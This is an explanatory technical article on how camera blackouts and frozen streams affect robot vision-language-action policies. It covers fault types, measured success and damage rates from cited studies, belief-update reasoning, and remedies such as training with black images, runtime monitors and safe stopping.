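# When a robot's cameras go black: detecting the fault, stopping safely and calling a person

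## The kinds of camera fault and the basic terms

Many robots now run a trained program that turns camera images directly into movements. Camera loss is any event that leaves such a robot without usable images while it is working. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a kitchen counter. One camera, called the scene camera, is on a stand and covers the whole counter. Another is on the wrist, just behind the gripper. Halfway across, both images turn black. The cup is still in the gripper, the motors still have power, and the program is due to output its next movement in a fraction of a second.

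That program is the robot's policy, which turns observations into actions. A policy can be a few hand-written rules, but in recent robots it is usually a neural network. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the common method, in which engineers train the network on demonstrations until it maps sensor readings to motor targets much as the demonstrator did.

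A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs robot movements. One example is π₀, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its Hugging Face model card, *π₀ (Pi0)*, lists the model's inputs as images from several viewpoints, the state of the robot's body and an optional instruction.

Measurements of the robot's own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening, are called proprioception. They need no light, so they keep coming when the cameras go dark, but not every policy uses them. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blackout vs. Freeze* that the version of π₀.₅ (the successor to π₀) released for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, does not use them. If both cameras went dark, an arm running that version would have only its instruction to go on.

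### From the lens to the policy

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, applied a failure modes and effects analysis to a car's front camera. This engineering method lists the ways each component can fail and traces what each failure does to the output. They classified every failure as producing either an altered image or no image.

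Many everyday problems start at the lens, where light enters the camera. Dirt, raindrops, condensation and scratches spoil part of the picture. A broken shutter can make the whole picture black, white or anything in between. Ice, or the hand of someone reaching past the robot, can cover the front glass. A dark room also belongs at this point on the path because the lens has no light to pass on, although nothing has broken.

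Behind the lens, a mosaic of coloured filters (the Bayer filter) and the image sensor turn light into numbers. Faults in these parts mostly leave a recognisable picture with defects such as false colours, dead pixels, dust shadows or parallel lines. In Ceccarelli and Secci's list, total losses of the picture come mainly from faults elsewhere in the camera. Water or an electrical overload in the camera body can stop it producing images. A failure of the image signal processor, the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture, can do the same. If the chip stops responding, the camera transmits nothing. If it stalls while correcting the distortion of a wide-angle lens, the image may freeze. "Dead sensor" is therefore best read loosely as a camera whose electronics no longer produce a picture of the scene.

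Faults can also occur in the data link or the driver, the software that collects frames from the camera and passes them on. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these faults for the sensors a car uses to observe its surroundings. A driver crash stops the data until the sensor or the process is restarted. Lost packets and dropped frames can be intermittent. Bad timestamps assign a good picture to the wrong moment. A robot arm has one weak point that a car lacks, the cable of its wrist camera, which bends with every movement.

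Possenti and colleagues also take three terms from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In the kitchen, the crashed driver is a fault, the use of an old picture in place of the current one is an error, and the arm's inability to get the cup to the shelf is a failure.

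Strictly speaking, a dark room is not a fault, because every component is working as designed. Possenti and colleagues place such environmental causes under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance. But they use "fault" broadly for both component failures and environmental causes, which seems right for a robot because it is just as likely to spill the coffee in either case.

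The image encoder is the part of the policy's network that converts each picture into a long list of numbers, which the rest of the network uses to compute the robot's movements. A camera fault can go unnoticed even when the encoder is working properly, because the encoder accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, and a black image produces a list of the same length as a picture of a kitchen.

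### What the policy actually receives

The encoder receives only a picture's pixels and any labels the software attached to them. The table therefore sorts the faults by what the encoder can receive, not by their physical cause.

| Fault | Where it arises | What can reach the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | Camera electronics | A black image, or no image |
| Covered lens | Just in front of one camera | Black or nearly black frames from that camera, on time |
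| Dark room | The surroundings | Black or nearly black frames from every camera, on time |
| Missing stream | Camera, cable or driver | An empty slot, a black filler image, or the last good frame |
| Frozen stream | Image processor, link or driver | The same old frame, again and again |
| Partly degraded image | Lens, filter, sensor or processor | A current picture with some content missing or false |

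In a blackout, the policy receives an all-black image, or no image, from a camera. A dead sensor, a covered lens or a dark room can cause one. If the image is all black, the policy can't identify the cause from a single frame from one camera. Comparing cameras helps a little, because a lighting failure should darken the scene and wrist views together, while a hand over a lens usually blocks only one. Whoever fixes the fault needs to know the cause, since the fix could be turning on a light or replacing a camera.

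When a camera's stream is missing, what the policy receives depends on a programmer's choice. In the tests in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a camera that has stopped delivers no further frames, and its availability flag drops to 0. Physical Intelligence's model code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, could mark a missing image in a similar way. The model always requires three images, one from a base camera and one from each of two wrist cameras, and each image comes with a mask, a yes-or-no value that is true if the image is valid.

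An unfilled camera slot is not unusual. The documentation of SGLang, software for running models on a server, lists one version of the robot policy π₀.₅ with two images and "one empty camera". Other software might fill the gap with black pixels or keep sending the last frame in its memory. Depending on the software, an unplugged cable can therefore give the policy the same input as an absent camera, a dark room or a kitchen where nothing moves.

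A mask helps only if the code that sets it detects the fault. Code that checks only whether a frame has arrived will miss a covered lens, because the black frames still arrive on schedule and at the right size.

Suh and colleagues define a freeze as the repetition of the frame from the moment the fault began, and they name sensor and communication failures as causes. A frozen frame on its own is sharp and well lit, and if nothing in front of the camera is moving, it matches what a working camera would deliver. Once the arm moves, the mismatch between the image and the arm's real position grows. The policy may then receive joint angles that place the gripper over the shelf together with an image that shows it over the counter.

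There is no sharp line between a degraded picture and an unusable one. One dead pixel probably does no harm, and a lens nine-tenths covered with flour is effectively black. Between these extremes, the limit depends on the task. A smear over the background may not matter, while the same smear over the cup's handle could ruin the grasp. Faults can also combine, as in Possenti and colleagues' example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation both scatter light. They warn that the symptoms of such combinations may be mistaken for natural variation in the scene.

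A dropped frame and a crashed driver look the same at the first missing picture, so the robot can tell them apart only by waiting to see whether more pictures arrive. Waiting does little harm if the arm is at rest, but it could burn someone if the arm is swinging hot coffee towards them.

### Unfamiliar input, harmless and dangerous

For most policies, a black frame is out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning input unlike the model's training data, so the model's output on it is untested. This is only a working definition. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition, and they set out two ways of thinking about OOD data.

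One approach is to compare distributions. Training examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, come from one distribution, P_train, and the examples the robot meets later come from another, P_test. A shift between the two can make what the model has learned unreliable. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. They class this as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *x* changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

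The other way is to look at a particular trained model and ask which of its predictions can be trusted. This catches cases that comparing distributions would miss, because a model can do badly on an input that belongs to its training distribution but is rare there. Blackouts could easily be such a case. If a training set had a handful of black frames among millions of good ones, black frames would be part of the training distribution, but the policy might still have learned nothing useful to do about them.

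An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. Sinha and colleagues imagine the drone's detector failing on types of object that were not in its training data. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree may cause one. An alarm that reports only "unfamiliar" would not distinguish the two cases, so they want the risk judged for the whole robot in its current situation, not for the vision model alone. Similarly, a black frame poses little risk while the arm is parked with an empty gripper, but much more while the arm is lowering a full cup next to somebody's laptop.

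### Why the policy moves anyway

One might expect a policy to balk at a meaningless image. Nothing in ordinary training gives it the means. Jiang and colleagues write the policy as a function: at each query it takes the camera images *I*, the body state *s* and the instruction *g*, and produces a chunk of the next *h* actions. Training goes through recorded demonstrations, compares the policy's proposed actions with the demonstrated actions *a\**, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In outline, it minimises the average of

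loss( π(*I*, *s*, *g*), *a\** )

over the whole set. Every term in that average pairs an observation with something the demonstrator did next. An answer such as "I cannot see" appears nowhere among the targets, and the output has no place to put it: the network returns a block of numbers for the motors, and any block of numbers is a movement. Standing still is one of the possible movements, and a policy may well have learned to hold still at certain moments, but no example connects stillness with blackness.

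π₀ learned by a method known as flow matching, in which the network turns random numbers into an action step by step, guided by the images and the other inputs. Feed it a black image and the steps run to the end as usual. They finish at some action, and the lack of anything to see does not interrupt them.

Adding black frames or missing cameras to the training data does not alone teach a policy to stop. Jiang and colleagues train policies with cameras marked as missing, but the target is still the action that the demonstrator took, with full sight, at that moment. This teaches a policy to carry on with less information. Teaching it to decline to act would need different targets, such as demonstrations of stopping, or a separate output for refusal, and somebody would have to decide when the policy should stop.

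Chunks add a further delay before a camera fault affects the robot's motion. A robot normally carries out the first few actions of a chunk before it queries the policy again, so when the cameras fail it may still be making movements computed from good images. During that short time, its motion can look entirely normal.

Sinha and colleagues write, "A robot must always choose an action to take". This holds even after a separate alarm has gone off, so any caution has to come from the system around the policy. One part of that system is a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the policy while it runs and raises an alarm. One of Agia's monitors looks for inconsistency over time in the policy's behaviour, while another uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures as well as text, to detect when a task is not progressing.

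After the alarm, the robot needs to enter a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without adding much risk. For the arm, this might mean standing still with the gripper closed and the cup upright. If the gripper needs power to hold on, switching off the power could make it drop the cup. For the drone, Sinha and colleagues suggest landing or flying on with reduced abilities. They add that somebody must first make sure the fallback creates no new hazard, such as a landing on a busy road.

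### Three separate questions

The cases are easier to compare if we make three separate judgments of how well a robot copes, rather than the single one the word "blind" suggests.

Here, a robot "knows" that it is blind if some component detects that the images are unusable and this changes what the robot does. A log entry that no other program reads does not count. So a robot with excellent cameras and a capable policy can still fail to know that it is blind if nobody has connected the check to the controls.

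Whether a robot can recover by itself, either by restoring its sight or by finishing the task without it, depends heavily on the cause. Software can restart a crashed driver, and a hand in front of the lens will probably move away, but a robot arm on a counter cannot replace its own camera. The robot can in principle finish without sight if little of the movement remains and its body measurements suffice. It can even do so without any component detecting the loss, so a successful delivery is very weak evidence that the robot can detect blindness.

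When its cameras go black, a robot arm needs to reach a safe state and call a person. It could do both without knowing whether the cause is a dead sensor or a dark room, and even if it can't finish the job. If it stops with a cup held upright but alerts nobody, it will stand there, drawing power to keep its grip, until someone happens to walk into the kitchen.

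## What robot policies do when one camera goes black or freezes

A policy may act on bad images for several seconds before a person can answer the robot's call for help. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh and colleagues measured what an arm does in that time. They tested two VLA models, π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, corrupting the image from one camera and leaving the other working. They recorded whether the arm finished its task and what it knocked aside, pressed against or dropped.

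### The experiment

Most of the runs were in the LIBERO simulator, where the arm has a scene camera and a wrist camera like the one in the kitchen. At each step the policy outputs seven numbers: three to move the gripper through space, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. Suh and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same 1,693 demonstrations. Both versions receive the images and the instruction. One also receives proprioception, here the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of its two fingers.

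Suh and colleagues simulated a blackout by setting every pixel of one camera's image to zero. Both blackouts and freezes can start either with the first image or just after the gripper closes. For the later start, the software waits until the fingers have stayed less than 2 cm apart for three steps, then waits a random number of extra steps, up to ten. A gripper that closes on nothing also meets this condition, so the arm isn't always holding an object when a late fault starts. The arm takes 20 steps a second, and an episode lasts at most 11 to 15 seconds.

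The table gives success rates for faults that last the whole episode. Each figure covers 450 episodes from three sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Proprioception | Both cameras working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Yes | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π₀.₅ | No | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
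| GR00T | No | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One bad camera makes between about half and nearly all of the attempts fail, even though the other camera still works. Freezing does more harm than blackout, except where no attempts succeed with either fault. Body measurements help π₀.₅ only when a camera fails. With working cameras, the version without them did slightly better, so an engineer who tested only with good images would see no reason to keep them.

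It is less clear which fault is worse when the picture is delayed rather than completely frozen. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that tests six robot models on LIBERO tasks, also compares missing views with outdated ones. π₀.₅ succeeded in 43.3% of episodes without the scene view and in 21.4% with an outdated one, which fits the results above. But a missing wrist view was worse than an outdated one, with 2.2% success compared with 19.7%. This is likely because the benchmark's "stale" category includes fixed delays as well as complete freezes, and a slightly late picture probably does less damage than one that never changes.

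A permanent freeze of the wrist view seems to be about the worst camera fault. In *WasserMan*, Belov, Erkhov and colleagues (2026) simulated an underwater vehicle with an arm that had to turn a valve or open a hatch. They used two other types of policy, both smaller than a VLA model and given up-to-date proprioception. With live images, these policies completed between 78% and 100% of their runs. When the software repeated the first wrist image throughout, they completed none of 360 runs.

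Belov and colleagues then gave each run the live wrist images from a different run. The valve policies again failed every time, but the hatch policies opened the hatch in 89% and 100% of runs. So for the hatch, moving images from the wrong run worked about as well as the correct ones. The frozen image was probably a problem there more because it didn't change over time than because it showed the exact scene inaccurately.

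### Why losing the wrist camera hurts more

These policies relied more on the wrist camera than on the scene camera to see objects, even though the scene camera covers the whole table. Suh and colleagues tested what the policies use from each view by removing chosen things from one camera's simulated picture without changing the physics. With the objects missing from the wrist view, success fell to 2.7% for π₀.₅ and to zero for GR00T, although the scene camera still showed every object. With the objects missing from the scene view instead, the versions with proprioception still succeeded in 42.0% and 82.7% of episodes, respectively.

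The policy relies more on the wrist camera as the gripper nears the target, and just before a grasp the scene camera has almost no effect on where the gripper goes. Suh and colleagues tested this by shifting the target 3 cm in one camera's picture but not the other's, then comparing the policy's proposed movement with the one it would have made if both pictures had shown the shift. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, π₀.₅ with proprioception made about 87% of the full correction if only the wrist view showed the shift, and 3% if only the scene view did. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%.

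Jiang and colleagues, who withheld camera streams entirely, likewise found that losing one wrist camera can hurt performance more than losing both wider-view cameras. Models learn this reliance on the wrist view in training, though, and not all of them do. Five of the six models in *LIBERO-VPro* depended more on the wrist view. The sixth, LaWAM, succeeded in 35.0% of episodes without its wrist view but in only 0.9% without its third-person view.

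### Similar success rates, different damage

Success rates don't distinguish between a failed episode in which the arm hovers over the table and one in which it sweeps the table clear, so Suh and colleagues added physical measures. They count a non-target object as disturbed if it stays more than 2 cm from its starting place for six steps in a row. They define sustained high force as a contact force above 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load, for at least a quarter of a second.

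Across 150 episodes with a wrist camera fault from the start, π₀.₅ disturbed objects in 42.7% of episodes when the image froze and 5.3% when it went black. Sustained high force occurred in 36.0% of the frozen episodes and none of the black ones. When Suh and colleagues counted only the first 105 steps, the version with proprioception still disturbed objects in 23.3% of frozen episodes and 2.0% of black ones. They used this limit because recording stops when the arm completes its task, so differences in episode length could explain part of the gap.

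Blackout tends to suppress movement, and an arm that barely moves does little damage. A frozen wrist image tends to keep the arm moving instead. The image still shows the gripper short of the target however far it has travelled, so the policy plausibly keeps commanding the same approach.

A policy can also complete a task unsafely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA models, classifies both successes and failures as safe or unsafe. Even the strongest policy it tested had successes in which the arm created a hazard along the way.

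A black image is not always less harmful than a frozen one. If the camera fails after the gripper has closed, the robot may drop the object. Suh and colleagues counted a drop when the arm had lifted the target, both fingers lost contact with it, and the target then fell more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second. They also counted episodes in which a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. The next table gives both measures for wrist-camera faults that began after the gripper closed, with 150 episodes per condition.

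| Policy | Proprioception | Drop, wrist black | Drop, wrist frozen | Overspeed, wrist black | Overspeed, wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Yes | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| π₀.₅ | No | 28.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 30.7% |
| GR00T | Yes | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| GR00T | No | 42.7% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 58.7% |

With working cameras, drops occurred in 2% of episodes or fewer. A picture frozen after the grasp still shows the fingers closed around an object, which may be why the gripper mostly stays shut. A black picture shows no object, and a policy without proprioception doesn't receive the finger positions either. With proprioception, the difference in drops between the two faults is small enough to be due to chance. The drop rule can also count an object that the arm places in the wrong spot, but this is unlikely to explain a drop rate of 42.7%.

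For the arm with the coffee, the main risk is therefore to the cup when the wrist camera goes black, and to whatever is near the arm when the camera freezes. A single score for "robustness to camera faults" would average these two risks.

### How quickly the arm goes wrong

Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with that of the command at the same step of a matching run with good images. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the first 20 steps (one second) of a freeze, the median cosine was 0.99 or 1.00 for all four policies and either camera. Between steps 50 and 80 (2.5 to 4 seconds), it was 0.33 or lower in every case.

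A blackout takes effect at the policy's next query. π₀.₅ carries out five actions between queries and GR00T eight, so the delay is at most 0.25 and 0.4 seconds respectively. At first, the blackout changes how far the arm moves more than the direction it moves in. In most policies, the arm's early direction stayed fairly close to normal, with a cosine of 0.85 or higher between the two. But in GR00T without proprioception, a black wrist camera lowered the cosine to 0.50 within the first second.

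Gripper commands can change just as fast. Suh and colleagues blacked out both images in stored observations and queried π₀.₅ once, without running the arm. The gripper commands shifted substantially in the version without proprioception but stayed closer to normal in the version with it.

A runtime monitor can detect a blackout from a single frame, but if the arm is holding something, the monitor needs to act before the black frame reaches the policy or very soon afterwards. Within 50 steps of the fault, GR00T without proprioception had dropped the object 17.3 percentage points more often when the wrist camera went black than when it froze.

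A frozen camera leaves more time to respond than a black one. For π₀.₅, freezing the wrist camera caused no more overspeeding than blacking it out in the first 50 steps, and the two differed only later. But the arm's motion looks normal for the first second or so, so a monitor that checks only motion would miss the fault. To detect it, the monitor would have to compare successive images, or compare the image with the joint angles.

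The effect of a camera fault also depends on how much of the task remains. In a further set of runs with π₀.₅ and proprioception, the policy succeeded in 34 of 150 episodes when the scene camera was black from the start, and in 132 when it went black while the arm was already holding the object. When the scene camera froze instead, the policy succeeded in 9 episodes if the fault was there from the start and 47 if it began with the object in hand. So an arm that has already picked up its object can usually finish without the scene camera, but an old image from that camera causes most attempts to fail.

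Short interruptions do less harm. When *LIBERO-VPro* corrupted the images only for brief periods, with black frames or visual noise, π₀.₅ still succeeded in 82.8% of episodes.

### What proprioception can replace

The scene camera shows the policy both the objects and the robot itself. Proprioception can replace the view of the robot. When Suh and colleagues hid the arm links and the palm of the gripper from the scene view, π₀.₅ succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. With proprioception, the share of episodes in which certain joints came close to their limits also fell, from 42.7% to 8.0%.

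Joint angles and finger positions show where the robot's hand is, but not where an object such as a cup is. With the objects hidden from the wrist view, π₀.₅ succeeded in 2.7% of episodes whether or not it had proprioception. With proprioception, though, the arm touched things other than its target in 9.5% of steps, compared with 12.6% without it.

Suh and colleagues tried to compensate for a failed camera by giving more weight to proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body. They increased the network's attention to these measurements, which gives them more influence on its internal calculations. With a black scene camera, success fell from 24.7% with no adjustment to zero at the strongest setting. The same kind of adjustment also hurt performance with good images. A policy that learned to combine images and body measurements in certain proportions apparently can't switch to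 different ones.

### Two remedies and their side effects

One remedy is to include black images in the training data. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's picture with a black one in 20% of the training samples for π₀.₅ and kept the target actions the same. For the scene camera, this raised the success rate under blackout from 22.0% to 94.0% and did not reduce it with good images. For the wrist camera, the success rate under blackout rose from 20.7% to 73.3%.

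Training with black images also helped somewhat when a camera froze, even though the training included no frozen images. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7% to 53.0%, and with a frozen wrist camera from zero to 30.0%. But the training protects only against failures of the camera that was blacked out. A policy trained with black scene images did no better than before when the wrist camera went black. Splitting the black images between the two cameras helped when either one went black, but most of the improvement with frozen cameras disappeared. GR00T never succeeded more than 6% of the time with a frozen wrist camera under any of these training methods.

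Training with black images had mixed physical effects. When the scene camera froze, training with black scene images reduced the share of episodes with disturbed objects from 25.3% to 6.0%, still above the 1.3% with good images. When the wrist camera froze in tests of π₀.₅ without proprioception, training with black wrist images cut overspeeding from 2.93% to 0.39% of steps. But it also raised contact with things other than the target from 5.91% to 9.98% of steps, and the success rate stayed at zero.

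The other remedy needs no retraining. Suh and colleagues ran 2,550 ordinary training images through the encoder of π₀.₅ and averaged the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that it produced, position by position. The software treats a camera as failed if every pixel is zero or if the picture exactly matches the one at the previous query. It then gives the rest of the network the average in place of the faulty picture's embedding, a method they call mean-embedding replacement. The software therefore detects the fault but changes only the policy's input, so the arm keeps moving.

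With a frozen scene camera, the swap raised successes from 9 to 102 in 150 episodes and made disturbed objects less common. With a black scene camera, it raised successes from 34 to 97 in 150, but episodes with disturbed objects doubled from 10 to 20. With so few of these episodes, the true increase in disturbances could be much smaller. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy may treat the average as a valid view and start moving again, without any current information from that camera. If so, the black image had been preventing some disturbances by keeping the robot from moving.

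When the wrist camera was black from the start, the swap made almost no difference (36 successes against 35). When the camera went black while the arm was holding the object, the swap reduced successes from 130 to 100. An engineer who tested the swap only on scene-camera faults would have missed this harm.

Blocking the faulty camera's data from the rest of the network was no more reliable, even with the faulty camera known in advance. With a frozen scene camera, it raised the success rate of the published version of π₀.₅ from 1.3% to 47.3%, but it gave no comparable gain in two versions that Suh and colleagues had trained themselves. Knowing which camera is faulty does not help much if the policy has never learned to work without it.

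### Tests on real arms

Suh and colleagues also trained π₀.₅ to put a black block in a bowl with a WidowX, a small tabletop arm, using 100 demonstrations with good images. The versions with and without proprioception each ran ten trials in five conditions: both cameras working, either one black, or either one frozen. The controller limited the size of each movement and kept the joints away from the ends of their range, which gave the arm some protection against violent motion. An operator recorded every drop and every contact with anything but the target. As in the simulator, some successful trials still included unintended contact.

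With the scene camera black, one of the two versions succeeded in nine of its ten trials. *LIBERO-VPro* also tested π₀.₅ on a real robot, but with a different arm, the Franka Research 3. With the third-person camera black, the policy succeeded in none of ten attempts at picking up and placing an object, and in one of ten at moving an object across the table. When that camera was instead delayed by one planning cycle, the policy succeeded in two of ten attempts at the first task and all ten at the second. The arms, tasks and training demonstrations all differ, and nobody has separated their effects. The samples are also small: nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A success rate measured on one robot is therefore a poor guide to how another robot will perform with the same camera black.

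Suh and colleagues blacked out or froze only one camera at a time, in simulated tasks that were over within 15 seconds. They tested no runtime monitor that could halt the arm, and no policy could decline to act. Their results still allow a rough estimate of what stopping would gain and lose. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, π₀.₅ with proprioception succeeded in none of 150 episodes, so halting at once would have lost no deliveries and prevented a good deal of damage. When the wrist camera went black while the arm was holding the object, the same policy succeeded in 130 of 150. Stopping immediately would have avoided 20 failures but lost most of those 130 deliveries. A rule for stopping would need to take into account what each failure might break or whom it might hurt.

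## What a robot can still do when every camera is lost

In Suh and colleagues' runs, the arm always had one working camera left. A power cut that darkens the kitchen, or a crash in the program that collects both camera streams, removes the scene and wrist views at once. The arm then has only its instruction, its joint angles and whatever its software kept from the last good images. With these it can rarely pick up a loose object and put it in the right place, but it can sometimes finish a movement guided by a hinge or rail, and it may still be able to stop safely.

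### What a black frame adds to the robot's estimate

A robot can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. In the kitchen, a state might be the positions of the cup and the gripper. Kaelbling et al. (1998) explain how to update a belief in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty.

The update starts with a prediction. From the old belief *b* and the latest action *a*, the robot computes the probability *p* of each new state *s′*:

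*p*(*s′*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *b*(*s*)

The sum runs over all the old states *s*, and *T* is the probability that the action leads from *s* to *s′*. The robot then reweights the prediction using its new observation *o*:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × *p*(*s′*) / *N*

Here *O* is the probability of getting that observation in state *s′*, and *N* is the sum of the numerator over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers that of the others.

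Now suppose the observation is a black frame from a dead camera. A black frame is equally likely wherever the cup is, so *O* has the same value *c* in every state. The top line becomes *c* × *p*(*s′*), and its total *N* is *c*. Dividing by *N* cancels *c*, so *b′* equals *p*. Black frames therefore leave the prediction unchanged, however many arrive.

Kaelbling et al. use a small example to show what a working sensor contributes. A robot is in one of four cells in a row, and its sensor detects only whether it is in the third cell, which is the goal. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot one cell west. If a wall at either end of the row blocks a move, the robot stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4.

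After one move east, the predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. If the sensor works and reports no goal, the probability for the third cell, which is the goal, falls to zero and the others rise to 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If the sensor is dead, the robot keeps the predicted probabilities, so it has a one-in-three chance of being at the goal but cannot tell whether it is there.

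Kaelbling et al. point out that a properly computed belief already holds everything that past actions and observations reveal about the current state. VLA models don't compute a belief explicitly, but the same limit applies to them. A larger network might make better use of the images from before the fault, but it can't extract the cup's position from black frames, because they look the same wherever the cup is.

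The cancellation requires a black frame to be equally likely in every state. If the robot's own arm may have moved in front of the lens, a black frame makes arm positions that block the lens more probable. The robot then learns something about its arm and the cause of the fault, but still nothing about the cup.

### How quickly the estimate becomes useless

Suppose the arm is on a wheeled base and the robot knows an object's position relative to its gripper to within 2 mm. Each step of movement adds an independent error of 1 mm, because the wheels slip a little. Treat both figures as standard deviations, the usual measure of a typical error. Independent errors add as squares, so the typical error after *n* steps is

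√(2² + *n* × 1²) mm

At 20 steps a second, this comes to 4.9 mm after one second and √104, or about 10 mm, after five seconds (100 steps). If the fingers have 5 mm of clearance on each side of the object and the errors follow a normal distribution, the object is within the clearance about 99% of the time at the start and about 38% of the time after five seconds, which is too unreliable for a tight grasp.

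Assuming that the errors are independent gives a low estimate of drift, because errors in random directions partly cancel. If the wheels always slipped the same way, 100 steps would add 100 mm of error. But an arm bolted to the counter may not drift like this at all, because its joint sensors measure every angle afresh and a cup that nobody touches stays where it was. Drift matters most for robots on wheels or legs, for drones, and for objects that slip in the gripper or that people move.

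The Kalman filter, a common method for tracking position and speed, also calculates how uncertain its estimates are. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009) uses a variable γ that is 1 when a measurement arrives and 0 when it is lost on the way. The uncertainty grows at every step as the robot moves, and the filter corrects its estimate only when γ = 1. In a total blackout, γ stays at 0 for the images, so they can't correct the estimate.

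A single good image can remove most of the position error that builds up while the cameras are out. If an image after five seconds locates the object to within 2 mm, the combined error falls from about 10 mm to just under 2 mm. This may partly explain why short interruptions did so much less harm than permanent ones in the LIBERO-VPro tests. It also means that a robot usually gains more from getting its camera back than from any calculation it could do without one.

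### When movement reduces uncertainty

A blind robot can become more certain of its position by moving toward a wall. In the row of four cells, after a robot with a dead sensor moves east a second time, the predicted probability that it is in the last cell is 0.57. If it keeps moving east, that probability settles at about 0.89, because the wall stops it from going any further and most of its possible paths end in that cell.

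Robotics researchers have used this effect deliberately. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason dropped a flat object into a tray at a random angle, then tilted the tray. The object slid along the walls and into corners, and some tilts reduced the number of orientations it could be in. For some objects, a planned sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. The textbook section *12.5.2 Nonprehensile Manipulation* describes such a demonstration with an L-shaped Allen wrench and concludes that knowing which motions the robot carried out can itself reduce uncertainty.

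The tilts don't always need planning. In *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues found that long sequences of random actions could also bring an object towards a single final pose. They confirmed this in simulation and on a real robot, though only under some circumstances.

The belief argument shows that a blind robot can be useful only if it gets information from somewhere other than the black images. In the tray, that information comes from the walls and a good model of how things slide. The same method would spill a cup of coffee, and ordinary demonstrations don't train a policy to use it. But many kitchen drawers, doors and racks can move in only one way, so a robot might be able to operate them without seeing them.

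### Taking away every camera in a simulated kitchen

Jiang and colleagues tested this with MAIL-Bench, a benchmark of 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Five involve picking up an object and placing it somewhere else, and six involve small appliances and similar equipment, such as a kettle, a stand mixer and a dishwasher rack. The other seven involve larger fixtures, such as drawers and taps, or driving across the kitchen. Each task has 50 fixed scenes, for a total of 900.

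A policy first attempts each scene with every camera working. If it succeeds, the software records how long it took and restarts the scene from the same saved state with the same random seed. In this second run, the software turns off some or all of the cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the recorded time, so slow and fast policies lose cameras at comparable points in the task. The cameras stay off until the episode ends. In the harshest condition, the policy loses every camera and has only proprioception and the instruction.

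Jiang and colleagues score each condition by the share of successes that survive it:

retention = scenes still solved after the loss / scenes solved with all cameras

If a policy solves 40 scenes of a task with its cameras on and 10 of those 40 after losing them, its retention is 0.25. Counting only scenes the policy solved with its cameras on excludes failures that would have happened anyway, which is important here because the policies often failed even with every camera working. π₀.₅ solved 362 of the 900 scenes with all its cameras, and GR00T N1.5, an older version of the NVIDIA model that Suh and colleagues tested, solved 405.

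GR00T N1.5 solved 183 pick-and-place scenes with its cameras on. When it lost all vision 30% or 45% of the way through, it solved none. When it lost vision at 60%, it solved two, retaining 0.010 of its successes. π₀.₅ did slightly better at 60%, retaining 0.089.

Retention was higher when the object could move in only a few ways. When the cameras were lost at the latest onset, GR00T N1.5 still slid the dishwasher rack in 54% of the scenes it had previously solved and closed the fridge in 46%. A rack runs on rails and a fridge door turns on a hinge, so a push in roughly the right direction may be enough. The benchmark does not isolate this cause, but the belief argument implies the same pattern.

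### Training a policy to expect missing sensors

Engineers can prepare a robot for sensor failure by removing sensors at random during training. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) does this with policies that learn by trial and error. For each training batch, the software picks a random group of sensors, always fewer than the full set, and drops each sensor in the group with a fixed probability. A mask marks which joint readings are missing, while a dropped image is left out of the network's input. This forces the policy to learn actions that work with many subsets of its sensors.

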